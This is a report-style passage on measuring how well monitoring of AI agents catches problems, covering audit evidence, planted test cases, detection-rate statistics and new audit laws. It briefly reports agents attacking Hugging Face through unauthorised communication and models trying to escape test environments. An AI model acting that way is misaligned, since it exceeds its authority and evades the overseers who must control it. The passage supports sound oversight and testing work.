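Later evidence is more favourable to self-regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Organisations were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with the case for large expected penalties, although close surveillance is also a form of pressure.

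Organisations with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, reports a similar conclusion from an earlier working paper by the same researchers. So a regulator that catches an insurer hiding wrongful refusals should not accept a promise of better self-monitoring as the only remedy.

The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The factories studied had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which for most of them was less than proper measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. This happened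 despite seemingly strict rules. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
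- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most.

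The old audits fit Power's description well, but the experiment shows that audits can work if auditors don't depend on the company they audit. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Signs an assessor can check

An assessor can start with records the insurer already has. The following signs justify a closer look, but most can have an innocent explanation.

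| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly every flagged action | Nearly all the flags are false | Whether the approval rate fits the precision of the flags |
| Reviews are too short for anyone to read the record | One reviewer closed a group of flags with the same cause | The fastest reviews, against phone and file-access records |
| Criteria never change | The agents, tools and types of fraud have not changed | Whether anyone retested the criteria after each release of the agent |
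| Reviewers close flags without giving reasons | One recorded reason covers the whole group, or the software lost the notes | Whether a colleague can reconstruct the decision |
| Outsiders report problems first | The outsider saw something the insurer could not | Whether the insurer already had evidence of the problem |

The share of flagged actions that reviewers approve reveals little about how well they review unless the precision of the flags (the share that are real problems) is also known. A team that makes no mistakes would approve 98% of flagged actions if 18 of 1,018 flags were real problems, but only 70% if 17 of 57 were. In the second case, a team that approved 98% would stop at most one of the 17 problems.

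Review times are easier to judge when the procedure includes a step that leaves its own record. For example, a handler has to ring the policyholder before releasing a payment to a changed account. If she released forty such payments in half an hour and the phone system recorded only two calls, she did not follow the procedure. Only a software failure would excuse releasing a held payment without a recorded reason. After reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on faulty training environments, Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

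When an outsider is the first to report a problem, this may point to a failure inside the company, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. According to a letter to Anthropic from Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the attack that an internal team had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication as early as late May and that nobody escalated its significance. If monitoring were judged by the number of suspicious events noticed, the team's observation would have counted as a success. An assessor should therefore follow a sample of warnings to the end and check what the company did about each.

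### Testing with planted cases

To measure detection, the assessor needs cases with a known answer. Suppose she invents 60 bad tasks, such as payments to an account number taken from a forged email, and mixes them with the insurer's real claims. The criteria flag 54 of the 60 bad tasks. The best estimate of the detection rate is therefore 90%, but a different set of 60 could have given a different result.

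A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the estimate. If p̂ is the share caught, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is:

[p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Catching 54 of 60 planted cases gives an interval of about 80% to 95%. If the planted cases resemble real ones, the insurer is missing roughly one to four of its 20 bad tasks a week. Catching 216 of 240 would also give an estimate of 90%, but with a narrower interval of 86% to 93%.

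The result for each criterion is much less certain. If the assessor divides 60 cases among eight criteria, each gets seven or eight. Monitoring that catches only 69% of cases under a criterion would still have a 5% chance of catching all eight. The assessor should assign more cases to the criteria that guard against the worst harm.

Planting all 60 cases in one week would give the reviewers 80 bad tasks that week instead of 20, and people find problems more easily when problems are common. Planting three a week for 20 weeks would distort the test much less. The assessor should also follow every case to a final decision. If reviewers wrongly release 6 of the 54 flagged payments, the whole scheme has stopped only 48 of the 60, or 80%.

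To plant a test case, the assessor can insert a payment request as though the agent had made it, and check that the harness logs it. If she sends the agent a forged email instead, the agent may recognise the forgery, and then there is no bad action for the monitoring to catch. The payee's account should belong to the insurer, so that no money is lost, and the policyholder's phone number should reach someone on the assessor's team. The assessor keeps a confidential list of the planted cases so that the insurer can later remove them from its counts of real problems.

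#### When planted cases are too easy

A high score can mislead if planted cases are easier to detect than real ones. Suppose the planted cases resemble only 60% of the insurer's real problems. If the criteria catch 90% of the problems that resemble planted cases but only 50% of the rest, the true detection rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. The confidence interval does not account for this difference because it covers only random sampling error. Pitis and colleagues' small language model missed more violations in real insurance calls than in synthetic conversations.

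Someone who has read the criteria is likely to write test cases that match them. For example, every planted theft might use an account that changed within the past 30 days. The insurer can ask a fraud investigator who has not seen the criteria to write some of the cases, and can borrow others from competitors.

Rebuilding past problems with new names and amounts makes test cases more realistic. But if the insurer uses only problems its monitoring found, it is testing the monitoring on cases already known to be detectable. Problems that a policyholder or a bank reported first make a harder test.

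### Why a random sample finds so little

A random sample of unflagged tasks can miss rare problems, although reading one seems to avoid the difficulty of inventing realistic cases. Suppose the insurer's staff read 3,000 such tasks and find no problem. If a share *p* of unflagged tasks were bad, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is therefore the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence. With 100,000 tasks a week, that bound allows for about 100 bad tasks, five times as many as the insurer really has.

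Monitoring that caught nothing would still have about a 55% chance of passing this test. All 20 bad tasks would be among the week's unflagged ones, but a sample of 3,000 would contain only 0.6 of them on average, so the reviewers would often find none. At ten minutes per task, reviewing the sample would take the insurer 500 hours.

A larger sample is not practical either. The insurer would have to read about 150,000 unflagged tasks without finding a problem to show that it misses no more than two bad tasks a week. That is more tasks than it completes in a week.

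Random samples are still useful for finding common faults. If 2% of refusal letters fail to explain the refusal, a sample of 300 letters should contain about six that fail to do so. A random sample can also reveal a kind of problem that nobody thought to plant.

### Evidence from outside the monitoring system

Justified complaints give an upper limit on the detection rate. Suppose the insurer's monitoring catches 195 problems in 13 weeks, and customers' complaints reveal 35 that it missed. The detection rate is then at most 195/230, or 85%, and it is lower if there were problems that neither monitoring nor customers noticed. Complaints are of little use for some criteria, because customers may never find out about a problem such as an agent opening their medical letters.

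The insurer's bank and repair firms hold other evidence. Comparing the bank's list of payments with the log shows whether the log is complete, but not whether the criteria work. To test the criteria, the assessor can take each fraud notice or recall request from a bank and check whether the insurer had already flagged the payment. A complaint from an unpaid repair firm can also reveal a payment that went to the wrong account.

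A second team can search where problems are most likely. Suppose it examines 2,000 tasks from the same 13 weeks, all involving reopened claims or recently changed accounts. The team can't see which tasks the monitoring flagged. It finds 40 problems, or 2% of the sample, which is a hundred times the usual rate. The monitoring had caught 30 of the 40, so its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%.

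Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. If the second team's 40 problems are typical, the insurer had about 195 × 40/30, or 260, problems in the period. That is 20 a week, and the monitoring missed about five of them. This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams overlook the same kinds of problem, the estimate is too low.

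The second team's estimate of 75% is lower than the 90% from the planted cases. Their intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference, but easy planted cases would also produce a gap in this direction. The assessor should report both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement.

Reviewers can also tell an assessor things that are not in any log, such as a manager's order to clear the queue by Friday whatever it contains. Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to provide a channel for such information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern and send quarterly summaries to directors.

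### Asking for evidence of operation

Auditors distinguish the design of a control from its operation. A policy requiring someone to review network logs is evidence of design. Evidence of operation would include records of who reviewed the logs, when, and what they did about anything unusual.

When members of Congress asked Anthropic about the collection and review of its network logs, they were asking for evidence that its monitoring worked in practice, which a company can't provide by describing its policy. The answer would also help distinguish a failure to collect logs, which requires new recording, from a failure to read them, which requires new reviewers.

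Anthropic did not answer in its first reply, but that does not prove that nobody reviewed the logs. Anthropic gave an assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Casar also objected that outsiders could not test this assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs. He was right that an assurance is not evidence, but an independent evaluator could examine sensitive logs without making them public.

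Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to its internal cybersecurity tests. When a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sound design. To check that it works, an assessor would ask how many alerts it has raised, who received them and how many planted escape attempts it has missed.

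At the insurer, an inspector could choose a date and a held payment at random. She would ask the handler who released it to show the phone record and explain the decision. She could also ask for the last criterion that the insurer changed because of a confirmed problem, and the test results from before and after it was changed.

### Outside checks and what has begun

Five kinds of outside check or standard now exist in law, in practice or as promises. They differ in what an outsider can see, how independent the outsider is and what the public learns.

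| Check | Access | Independence | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois' annual audits | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer hires the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other | The developer publishes a summary | Start in 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | No general right of access; the auditor must report gaps | Rules on conflicts of interest | The report goes to the company | Due by 1 January 2029 |
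| EN 18286, a European standard | None for outsiders | The provider applies the standard itself | None required | Available to providers since October 2026 |
| METR's investigation at Anthropic | Transcripts and confidential information from staff | An outside organisation working under an agreement with the company | Findings still to come | Agreed and under way |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Potentially the companies' daily work | They would work inside the companies they assess | Depends on the terms | Promised in September 2026 |

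#### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' own published plans for managing severe risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and have technical expertise. An audit could still find full compliance with a framework that contains little about monitoring deployed agents.

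According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material. The public will see much less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. This summary could omit a weakness in the monitoring that appears in the full report.

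The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The ban on financial interests prevents an auditor from owning shares in the developer, for example, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. To follow Gujarat's reform, Illinois would have to assign auditors itself, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat part of their work.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to hire them. AB 1405, signed in September 2026, covers audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling such audits. The law bars them from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), though licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. An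 earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

The auditor's report has to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available, which would be particularly useful for checking monitoring. For example, an auditor who asked for network logs and did not get them would have to record that. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

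Auditors also need standards to check against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with a defined set of expectations. The Californian law requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist.

#### A European quality-management standard

EN 18286 could supply some of those expectations. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems can manage quality, including how they monitor a system after it reaches the market. On 14 October 2026 it became the first standard the EU cited in its Official Journal under the AI Act, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Providers don't have to use it, but those that do are presumed to meet the quality-management requirements it covers.

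A quality-management standard covers a company's processes, so an audit against it can easily become the kind that Power criticised. A provider could have a documented procedure for monitoring, follow it every week and still catch few problems. An assessor should ask for a measured detection rate as well as evidence that the provider follows the standard.

#### Investigators and embedded evaluators

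METR has gone furthest in examining what agents did. In August 2026 it published a brief investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its later agreement with Anthropic lets it look for problems that the company has not reported. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full by a set date. Without that commitment, the public may see only what the company chooses to release.

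An investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, but an embedded evaluator could notice beforehand that alerts are going unread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, though these pledges are not evidence that any evaluator has started work.

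Working inside a company could also make evaluators less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Rotating evaluators and giving them the right to publish without the company's approval would reduce this risk, though the company would need time to remove security details and personal data before publication.

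None of these arrangements would test the monitoring of the insurer's household claims, but an insurance regulator could test it by adapting the Gujarat scheme. The regulator would assign an assessor to each insurer, pay the assessors from a levy on the industry, and have a second assessor repeat one test in five without warning. It would then publish each insurer's detection rate with its uncertainty interval. If preparing and following one planted case takes two hours, testing ten insurers with 60 cases each would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year, and the repeat tests would add 240.
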